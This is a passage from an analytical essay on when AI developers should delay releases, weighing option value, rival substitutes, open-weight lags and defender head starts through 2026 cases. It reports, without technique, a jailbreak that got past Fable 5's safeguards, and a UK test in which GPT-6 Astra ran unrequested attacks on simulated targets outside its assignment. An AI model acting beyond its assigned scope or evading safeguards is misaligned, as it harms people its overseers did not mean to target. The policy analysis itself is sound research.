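On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real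 time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it saw no other way to comply.

The government issued the directive because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details, that the company had seen the technique reveal a few minor flaws already known to others, and that this should not be grounds for recalling a model. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company tested other models, several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

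If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no capabilities they didn't already have. Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had strong reason to play the problem down, and the government may have based its assessment on evidence the company never saw. Still, the comparison with other models is specific enough that outsiders with the Amazon report could check it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Two things had changed:

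- Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.
- Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

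Expert researchers at a partner company found the bypass within days of Fable 5's launch, and they could have done the same work with the same model before launch. Because public use did not reveal the problem, the episode is weak support for learning by use. The launch did show how the government would react, which nobody had found out beforehand.

Anthropic and the government had much the same technical finding but drew opposite conclusions about whether the model should stay available, so that uncertainty had nothing to do with the model. Anthropic blames the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding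 would have scored low on the first of these criteria.

Premise 2 is about learning something that could change the decision, which assumes that people know how they should respond to a given finding. A developer that waits for test results without first agreeing on what would count as bad may get the results and still not know whether to release, leaving its staff to argue over what the results mean.

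### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in the same summer concerned what the model could do, which should be the easiest kind of uncertainty to resolve. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level on its capability scale, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it began giving access to a limited set of organisations.

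OpenAI found that the model had a dangerous capability and released it anyway. In the standard example, a developer that discovers a danger withholds the capability because its only other choice is to release it. OpenAI could also limit access, so it gave general customers a version that refuses advanced security requests and kept the full capability for a small group of testers. The finding seems to have affected who got which version much more than the timing of the release.

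A later result was evidence about what the model might do without being asked, rather than how much harm it could help people do, which the classification of 1 September had measured. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch began. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent. OpenAI may have seen these results before the launch, but outsiders could not weigh them until afterwards.

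### How fast evidence arrives

The most careful evidence in any of these fields comes from biology, and it took most of a year to produce. Earlier studies had mostly tested models' knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants then attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, ran the trial from June to August 2025, and published it in February 2026.

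The models made no clear difference to the main result. The workflow was completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group (four people) and 6.6 percent of the internet group (five people). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help might moderately hinder novices or more than double their chances.

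The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, and it is weaker still as evidence about later models. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 while the trial was running, and other developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared. A developer deciding in February 2026 whether to release its latest model therefore had results from a careful trial of models it had already replaced.

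Set side by side, the cases suggest that some questions take much longer than others.

| What someone was trying to find out | Start | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing readers find the full GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | About 9 months |
| Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory | June 2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months |
| What defenders can do with Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 45 days |
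| Whether GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Whether Anthropic could close the Fable 5 bypass | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days |

Five cases are weak evidence, and the starting dates are partly a matter of choice because developers test their models before they announce anything. But in these cases, answering questions about a model or its safeguards took weeks, while the two careful studies of how people respond took most of a year. The Glasswing figure was available quickly because it counts flaws found, and it takes longer to learn how many computers ended up running repaired software. Solaiman also says that substantial research on social effects, which staged release is meant to allow time for, generally takes many weeks or months and sometimes years.

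The standard example can show how such delays affect the case for waiting. It has two periods of three to four months each, so the results of an eight-month trial would arrive after both were over, and waiting for them would be pointless. Suppose instead that the capability stays useful, or dangerous, for six periods, a little under two years, and that everything else stays the same, including the discount factor of 0.9.

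| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 11.7 |
| Wait one period for a certain answer | 27.6 |
| Wait two periods | 20.9 |
| Wait three periods | 14.8 |
| Wait four periods | 9.3 |

A longer useful life makes it worth waiting longer, because a mistake would also last longer. With a useful life of six periods, a developer should be willing to wait up to three for a conclusive answer, but no real test gives one. A test that can miss a danger but never raises a false alarm needs a 14 percent chance of catching a real danger to justify waiting one period, 34 percent for two periods, and 69 percent for three. Eight months is between two and three periods, so a trial of that length has to be fairly reliable to be worth waiting for. The biology trial, in which nine people completed the workflow, probably was not reliable enough.

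This is a stronger argument against waiting for one particular study than against such studies in general. Researchers can run them on earlier models while developers train the next one, so the results arrive in time to set expectations. Quick tests can then show how far the new model differs from the old. If a trial had found that last year's models greatly helped novices, a developer would have little need to repeat it before worrying about this year's.

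### What a quiet delay proves

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers saw the original decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. It remained unclear which group was right after the nine-month delay, because nobody observed what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February. The year could have been quiet because the delay prevented misuse or because there was never going to be much misuse.

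The first users of Mythos Preview found over ten thousand serious flaws, but nobody can say how many of those flaws criminals would have found and used if the model had been public from April. Nobody can say how much harm, if any, the gpt-oss delay in 2025 prevented either.

Other developers' releases can partly substitute for the missing comparison. Models larger than GPT-2 came out in the autumn of 2019 and gave a rough idea of what an earlier release might have led to, although a few weeks left little time for misuse to appear, and the models and their users were different. Better evidence should be available for software flaws. Investigators can look for signs that attackers were using a flaw before defenders repaired it, or count how often others independently find the same flaw. Frequent rediscovery would make a head start for defenders very valuable, because attackers would soon have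 found those flaws anyway. If rediscovery is rare, most of the flaws might have stayed hidden for years.

Such work depends on records that developers would have to start keeping before a delay begins. Commey proposes noting four dates for every model: when the developer announces it, when hosted access opens, when the developer releases the weights, and when each relevant group first uses it effectively. The last date is usually missing, and without it nobody can distinguish a real head start for defenders from privileged access that protected no one. Project Glasswing's count of ten thousand flaws covers those that defenders found, whether or not they repaired them, and repairs were still part of the bottleneck when Anthropic expanded the programme.

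## How long the choice stays open when others can release

The argument's third premise is that a developer who waits can still decide later whether the world gets the capability. A rival, a thief or an open-weight project can take that decision away by supplying a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives people a comparable capability. While OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, two other developers published comparable models, and by the time it published the full GPT-2, larger models were already public. In both cases OpenAI still controlled its own release, but not whether the world would have the capability.

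### What a substitute does to the value of waiting

In the standard example, let *r* be the probability that a substitute becomes public after the developer has waited one period, but before it can use what it has learned. The world then gets the second period's benefits and harms whatever the developer does. That period is worth 2.25, as it would be if the developer had learned nothing. If no substitute appears, waiting is worth the usual 6.75. On average, waiting is therefore worth

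(1 − *r*) × 6.75 + *r* × 2.25 = 6.75 − 4.5*r*.

The quasi-option value has shrunk from 4.5 to 4.5 × (1 − *r*), while the loss from delay is still 2.5. Waiting is better than releasing now only if *r* is below 4/9, or about 44 percent.

That threshold assumes a perfect test. If the test detects a real danger with probability *q*, waiting is worthwhile only if *q* × (1 − *r*) exceeds 5/9. If the test detects four out of five real dangers, *r* has to be below about 31 percent.

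The threshold also holds only if the rival releases its substitute at the worst moment, after the public has gone without the capability for a whole period and just before the developer acts on its findings. If the rival would release halfway through the first period, the public loses only 1.25 from the developer's delay, and the threshold rises to 62 percent. If the rival would release tomorrow, the public loses almost nothing from the delay, but the developer gains nothing from it either.

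Sometimes a developer can guess roughly when a substitute will arrive, and so judge whether enough time will remain after a test to use the result. In the standard example, a month of waiting loses half as much as a month of withholding a dangerous capability saves, once that saving is multiplied by the probability that the capability is dangerous. If we ignore discounting, which matters little over a few months, the developer should wait for a perfect test if its lead over the substitute is at least one and a half times as long as the test, so a two-month test needs a lead of at least three months. If the test catches only half of all dangers, the lead must be at least twice as long as the test.

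Substitutes can come from several sources at once, which makes leads shorter than they look. Commey adds up the rates of independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, purchases through intermediaries and foreign releases. If an attacker has three independent routes that would each take two years on average, the first will succeed in eight months on average.

### Pre-emption

In the textbook case, the owner of an option can wait because nobody else can use it. An owner of mineral rights, for example, can leave the ore in the ground until the price rises. But if two firms can enter the same market and the first will take most of it, each has a reason to move just before the other, which economists call pre-emption. Both invest earlier than either would alone, and most of the value of waiting disappears even though the uncertainty is as great as before.

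Competition doesn't always push firms to move early. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), a working paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, describes a result by Weeds (2002) that two firms in a winner-takes-all research race may both hold back if the prize is uncertain enough. Firms also have less reason to pre-empt each other if the second to move can still make a good profit or can learn from the first firm's mistakes.

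Tan argues that these exceptions fail for two states racing towards general AI. Only the winner gets the prize, but a catastrophe would hit both states, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe therefore gives neither state a reason to let the other deploy first, and both deploy systems that have a negative expected value.

A variant of the standard example shows how this works and where it stops working. Suppose two developers have the same capability, and each puts the chance of danger at one half. A developer that releases alone collects the whole benefit of 10 per period. If both release, they get 5 each. The expected harm of 15 per period falls on both in full, whoever releases. Over two periods, and leaving out anything they might learn, one developer's payoffs are:

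| | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | 0 | −28.5 |
| Developer releases | −9.5 | −19 |

If the rival is going to release, the developer does better by 9.5 if it releases too, however large the harm is, as in Tan's argument. But if the rival is going to withhold, the developer should withhold as well. It should therefore release only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. With an expected harm of 100 per period instead of 15, it would have to be about 95 percent sure. A large shared danger does deter release, then, unless the developer is already nearly certain that its rival will release.

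Tan suggests two solutions, leaving something for the loser or making whoever causes the harm pay for it. The first already describes the market for AI models fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Anthropic still waited until June to offer the public a version with safeguards. It is unlikely to have waited if it expected the second release to be worthless. Tan's assumptions are too strong for most release decisions, though they may suit a contest for military dominance.

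### How far behind the substitutes are

For a developer deciding whether to publish weights or offer a dangerous capability to everyone, the most important substitute is a model whose weights others have already published. Several organisations now estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

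The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

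*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Over most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

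AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. The comparison stops at models from February 2026, just before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it can't show how soon an open model will match those two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in this field when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

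Later results suggest that the gap has not closed. The Decoder reports that the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2, though far behind the leading US models at offensive tasks. Its safeguards blocked neither exploit writing nor simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used an Epoch index that covers only cybersecurity and found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is near the top of AISI's range, but the two tests differ too much to show that it is growing again.

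Under the rule of one and a half, a four-month lead leaves room for a perfect test of about two months and three weeks, and a seven-month lead for one of about four months and three weeks. The tests of models and safeguards in the 2026 cases took 18 to 45 days, well within both limits. The biology trial took about eight months and would have needed a one-year lead. If the estimated lags are right, frontier developers usually have time to find out what a model can do before an open model matches it, but not to run a slow study of what people do with it.

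These figures measure the time between two public releases, so they are only a rough guide to the lead of a developer that withholds its model. That lead may be longer, because rivals can't study or distil a model they can't reach. It may be much shorter if another closed laboratory is only weeks behind, as OpenAI was in April. A rival's hosted model is a full substitute for ordinary users, but a poorer one for attackers as long as the rival's safeguards and monitoring work.

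Not everyone can use a capability on the day someone publishes it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, according to Commey. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. But attackers don't need their own hardware if they can rent access to an open model. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which completed less of the attack. At these prices, an attacker without a substitute probably lacks skill or a good enough model, and seldom lacks money.

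### Who has a substitute

So far *r* has been one number for the whole world. Commey's 2026 model gives different groups different chances of finding a substitute, and Commey's main claim is that restriction delays only people who have no substitute. The paper is a single-author preprint and its numbers are illustrative assumptions, so it is mainly useful for organising the question.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and large criminal groups, can look for substitutes. So can defenders, such as software maintainers and hospitals, though they may be slower. Opportunistic attackers do little searching and use whatever is publicly available. Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate. In the baseline, these adversaries take a little over a year on average (a rate of 0.95 a year) and defenders about 17 months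 (0.70).

#### The access result

Commey first works out how much of the future each group spends with the capability if the developer withholds it. Time further away counts for less. With a rate λ and a discount rate ρ, the share is

λ / (λ + ρ).

At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have the capability for 73 percent of the discounted future and defenders for 67 percent. Under restriction, adversaries have more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

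By the same reasoning, 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still have no substitute after a year of restriction. If the capability is equally useful to both, releasing it now would help defenders more than adversaries at that date. It would help opportunistic attackers most, because almost none of them would have found a substitute.

The result reverses at some other rates, or if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries need five years on average and defenders eight months, so release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'.

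The model depends heavily on the assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But the most likely substitute is an open-weight model, which both can download on the same day. If most substitutes are open-weight models, adversaries gain an advantage only through theft, better hardware or greater skill, and the gap between the two groups could be smaller than the model's separate rates imply.

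#### The substitution threshold

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less harm a developer prevents by withholding. Commey shows that there can be one critical rate above which broad release is better than controlled access. It is

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

Here θ is the net gain from control if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a share of all the harm they would do if they had the capability from now on. A higher θ means a stronger case for control. With the baseline discount rate and θ at one half, release is better than control if adversaries would need less than about 34 months on average to find a substitute. With θ at three quarters, that threshold falls to about 11 months.

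The threshold doesn't always exist. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or irreversible losses are large enough, θ is 1 or more and control is better however fast the adversaries are. If the benefits of release are very large, release is better even when no adversary has a substitute. So if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, that removes one reason for withholding, but the developer still has to compare misuse by everyone else with what defenders would gain.

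#### Whether a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a real head start only if they turn their access into working protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window ends. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

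In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The defenders have an 11 percent chance of finishing within the window and before the adversaries. Extending the window hardly helps, because even an unlimited one would give them only a one in nine chance. The year is a shorter head start than it looks, since adversaries will usually finish well before it ends.

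Commey's baseline is much more favorable to defenders, who deploy protection in about five months on average while adversaries take a little over a year. With these rates, a one-year window succeeds 70 percent of the time. A window of 63 days, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its public release of Fable 5, would succeed about a third of the time. Nobody knows the real rates, and the same window can work for one hospital and fail for another.

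#### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with almost none. In the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which performs only slightly better than immediate open weights with safeguards. He warns against reading that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

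He simulated 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 percent. The table shows how often controlled access was best in the lowest and highest quarters of an input's range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
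| How fast adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The shares also depend on how wide a range Commey allowed for each input. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent of combinations. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3 percent, close to the 33.4 percent for safeguarded open weights. The 43.6 percent is not evidence that most models should have open weights.

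The table suggests that better evidence would help most on the harm from opportunistic attackers. In this model, that harm affects the result more than the speed of sophisticated attackers does, although people who argue about rivals usually have states and large criminal groups in mind.

### How long a head start should last

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues ask how long defenders should have a new AI model to themselves. In their model, a laboratory chooses a policy, and then an attacker and a defender race over one or more software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users take another nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or take apart a shipped repair to see what it fixed.

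A better model raises each side's chance of completing a step in a given week. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from benchmark results. For example, the estimated weekly chance of writing a working exploit was 14 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 percent with Mythos Preview.

The average time for each step is one divided by its weekly chance, which shows why the order of access matters. By the paper's estimates, and leaving out the attacker's shortcut through a shipped repair, a single flaw takes this long:

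| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a repair | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

In this analysis, the defender ships first, on average, only if it has the new AI model while the attacker still uses the older one. Giving both sides the new model speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Withholding it from both also leaves the attacker ahead, because the defender has no advantage in access to offset its extra steps.

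For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. With two flaws, the 24-week window lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 per round under immediate public release to 0.27. When the researchers randomly varied the estimated probabilities, some window remained better than public release in 95 percent of trials for this step, and in at least 80 percent for each earlier pair of models they examined.

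The finding that some head start helps is therefore more robust than the estimate of its length. The 168-day figure depends on how much each week of delay costs the laboratory, for which no public data exist. Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range that gives an answer between zero and the maximum. They also warn that the conversion from rounds to calendar time is approximate.

The paper leaves competition between laboratories to future work, which is its most important omission for premise 3. It assumes that the attacker keeps using the older AI model until the laboratory chooses to release the newer one. A 168-day window starting on 7 April 2026 would have lasted until 22 September, and estimates from AISI and Epoch suggest that a comparable open-weight model could arrive before such a window ends or soon after. The paper's model also leaves out safeguards, so it can't represent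 Anthropic's separate public and vetted versions in June.

Attackers can also use a weaker model to exploit flaws that defenders find with a stronger one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can study a fix only after defenders have shipped it. If attackers can start when the fix appears in the public source code, finding flaws first helps defenders less unless they also ship fixes quickly.

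The windows in both papers show how long it may be worth delaying public access to let defenders prepare. They are not estimates of option value, because the laboratory in each paper learns nothing that changes its mind.

### "If we do not, others will"

Developers and governments often answer calls for delay by saying that their rivals will release the capability anyway. They are often right. On the estimates above, open-weight models reach a given closed-frontier level within four to seven months, and waiting has no learning value once the world has the capability. But developers and governments usually don't say when their rivals will release it, or to whom.

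If a rival will release in a year, a developer running a six-week test has plenty of time to learn something and act on it. If the rival will release next week, the developer learns nothing useful by waiting, but the public loses only a week's benefits. The argument that a rival will release anyway is strongest between these cases, when the release comes late enough that the public has missed meaningful benefits but too early for anyone to use the test's findings. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to say roughly when it expects the rival to release.

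It should also identify who would have the substitute. A state agency might have one today. A skilled criminal group might have one when the next good open-weight model appears, and an unskilled fraudster only when somebody builds a convenient tool around that model. Withholding can still be useful for a year against unskilled fraudsters even if it is pointless against the state agency. If the capability makes ordinary crime easy, unskilled fraudsters may account for most of the harm.

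What developers say and do also partly determines the chance that others will release. In the two-developer example, each releases because it expects the other to. Tan describes a version with better motives, which he calls benevolent preemption, in which a developer believes that its rivals are less careful and that it has to build the technology first to keep the world safe. He finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They can't all be right that their rivals are less careful, and if each acts on this belief, they all build the technology sooner.

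Public commitments can lower *r*. DeepSeek's policy of withholding the weights of world-frontier models by default removes one likely source of substitutes for as long as DeepSeek keeps to it. But the policy also lets DeepSeek publish more freely once someone else has released a stronger open-weight model, so one developer's release can lead others to stop holding back.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous, now contains a similar condition. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

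The change concerns developing models, and forgoing development is a bigger step than forgoing release, but it follows the logic of premise 3. If a competitor is equally advanced, a pause by Anthropic would not delay the capability for long, and the company would learn little that it could still use. Commey criticises rules based on capability alone for a related reason, since two equally dangerous models can call for different decisions if only one has substitutes.

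But if two leading developers both adopt this condition and are equally advanced, neither will pause, no matter how worried both are. This is the bottom right corner of the payoff table, where each is worse off than if both had held back. Pledging to pause if the competitor does too would avoid this outcome, provided each developer could check on the other.

A lead is also hard to measure, because every estimate compares models that outsiders have been able to test, and the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI may be unreleased. Anthropic could believe it was six months ahead of a competitor that had already finished an equivalent model, or it could abandon a pause because it wrongly believed a competitor had finished one.

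## What waiting costs, set against a small chance of catastrophe

A developer with a long enough lead can finish its tests before anyone else supplies the capability, but the public goes without it in the meantime. The argument's fourth premise is that this loss is smaller than the value of what the developer learns. The premise holds narrowly in the standard example, where waiting is worth 6.75 and releasing now is worth 4.75. A further loss from waiting of more than 2.0 would make releasing now the better choice.

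If waiting reveals the truth for certain, releasing now is better whenever

1.9 × (*b* − *pd*) > 0.9 × (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* at 0.25, releasing at once is better than waiting when *b* exceeds about 39 percent of *d*. If the benefit rises from 10 to about 11.6, or the harm falls from 30 to about 25.8, the developer should release at once. Nobody can estimate the benefits and harms of a new capability to within 15 percent, so a developer in this position can't be confident which side of that threshold it is on.

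Close to the break-even line, a mistaken estimate makes little difference. If *b* is really 12, a developer that waits loses 0.45. Larger errors matter more. If the harm is equally likely to be 15 or 45, waiting turns out 5.1 worse than release at 15 and 9.1 better at 45. Waiting is still 2.0 better on average, because the average harm is still 30.

### Benefits that come late and benefits that never come

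While a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, maintainers miss some flaws that they would have found and repaired with it. Other withheld capabilities would have helped researchers finish their work, doctors treat patients, or firms produce more.

Waiting only postpones some of these benefits. If a model would help mathematicians prove a theorem, they can prove it after the release and lose only the use of the result in the meantime. But a death during the delay is permanent, even if a cure arrives a month later, and so is the theft of a hospital's records through a flaw that somebody would have repaired with the model's help.

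In the standard example, waiting permanently loses the whole first-period benefit. Suppose instead that the capability brings a single benefit of 19 on the day of release, equal to the example's 10 now plus a discounted 9 later. Releasing now is still worth 4.75. Waiting for a certain answer is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 19 = 12.8, nearly twice as much as before, because a delay of one period reduces the benefit by only a tenth. If half of the benefit is of this kind and half recurs each period, waiting is worth 9.8. A developer therefore needs to know both how large the benefit is and how much of it a delay would destroy.

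Even a short delay can lead to many deaths if the withheld capability would have saved lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. If the capability would prevent one in 10,000 of them, a three-month delay would lead to about 1,500 deaths. But anyone who makes this argument has to show how the capability would prevent deaths. A model that finds software flaws, for example, saves lives only if defenders use it to stop an attack that would have killed people.

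### A comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators can also make two opposite mistakes. They can approve a drug that harms patients, or hold back a good drug while patients die of the disease it treats.

Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives in each of two periods but has a one-in-four chance of a side effect that would kill 30,000 people in each period. These invented figures match the standard example, measured in thousands of lives. They are not discounted, since a life saved next year is presumably worth as much as one saved now. Approving the drug now saves 5,000 lives on average. Waiting one period for a conclusive trial, then approving the drug only if it is safe, saves an average of 7,500.

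The regulator should wait, even though there is a three in four chance that the drug is safe, in which case 10,000 people it would have saved will die during the trial. If the drug saved more than 12,000 lives per period, the regulator should approve it immediately. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a drug that treats a deadly disease with no other treatment than for one that treats a mild complaint.

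The harm from releasing something too early is also easier to see than the harm from waiting too long. Investigators can often identify the people a drug has injured, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if it had arrived sooner. A regulator that wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long. An AI developer may have the same incentive, because journalists will trace an attack to its model but will rarely blame it for an attack that a model it withheld could have prevented. Unlike a regulator, however, a developer has a reason to release sooner, because it loses sales to competitors while it waits.

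The comparison is less helpful for open weights. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but a developer can't withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. The model's victims also never agreed to a trial, unlike the few thousand patients on whom a regulator can test a drug first.

### When withholding is irreversible too

In the argument for postponement, release is the irreversible step and withholding keeps choices open. In climate policy, both emitting greenhouse gases and preventing emissions are partly irreversible, since the gases stay in the atmosphere and a power company can't recover what it spends on equipment to prevent them. Climate economists have worked out how the two effects combine.

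*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the two effects as opposing temptations. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarizes an earlier model of Kolstad's that includes both effects. In that model, faster learning favours lower emissions now if prevention involves no sunk (unrecoverable) cost. If part of the cost is sunk, the effect could go either way.

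Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's two sufficient conditions, one for more caution and one for less. Epstein's analysis therefore can't settle whether the prospect of better information calls for stronger action on emissions today. Ulph and Ulph were answering economists who had claimed that it does, and they derived a new condition under which this irreversibility effect holds.

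Pindyck gives an example in which uncertainty favours less prevention. Each ton of a pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. Society can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year by spending an unrecoverable $2 billion. By his formulas, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours doing this once annual damage exceeds $16 a ton. At $20, acting now has a net benefit of about $0.5 billion.

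The damage per ton is uncertain and varies by about 20 percent a year, so it may fall and make spending now a waste. The option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, which is more than acting now is worth. Society should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would justify acting.

Other models lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr treat the future amount of pollution as uncertain, rather than the damage per ton. When this uncertainty is small, either the irreversible cost of cutting emissions or the irreversible damage from pollution can dominate. When it is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately, because expected damage grows with the uncertainty while the cost of prevention stays the same.

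Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, add that in Pindyck's models the permanence of the damage creates no option value of its own, so only one of the two irreversibilities affects the result. Earlier studies had concluded that people who ignore both irreversibilities do too much about pollution. In their own calibrated model, where both affect the result, Pommeret and Prieur find that such people may instead pollute too much.

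Three decades of this work have not established a general presumption in favour of either preventing damage or saving the money. There is also no general presumption for or against withholding AI capabilities if withholding them also causes permanent losses.

A developer that waits may lose its lead, along with customers who never come back. For the public, most of this loss is a transfer, since a rival gains what the developer loses. But the public is worse off if the rival is less careful, or if the lead would have funded safety work that nobody else will do.

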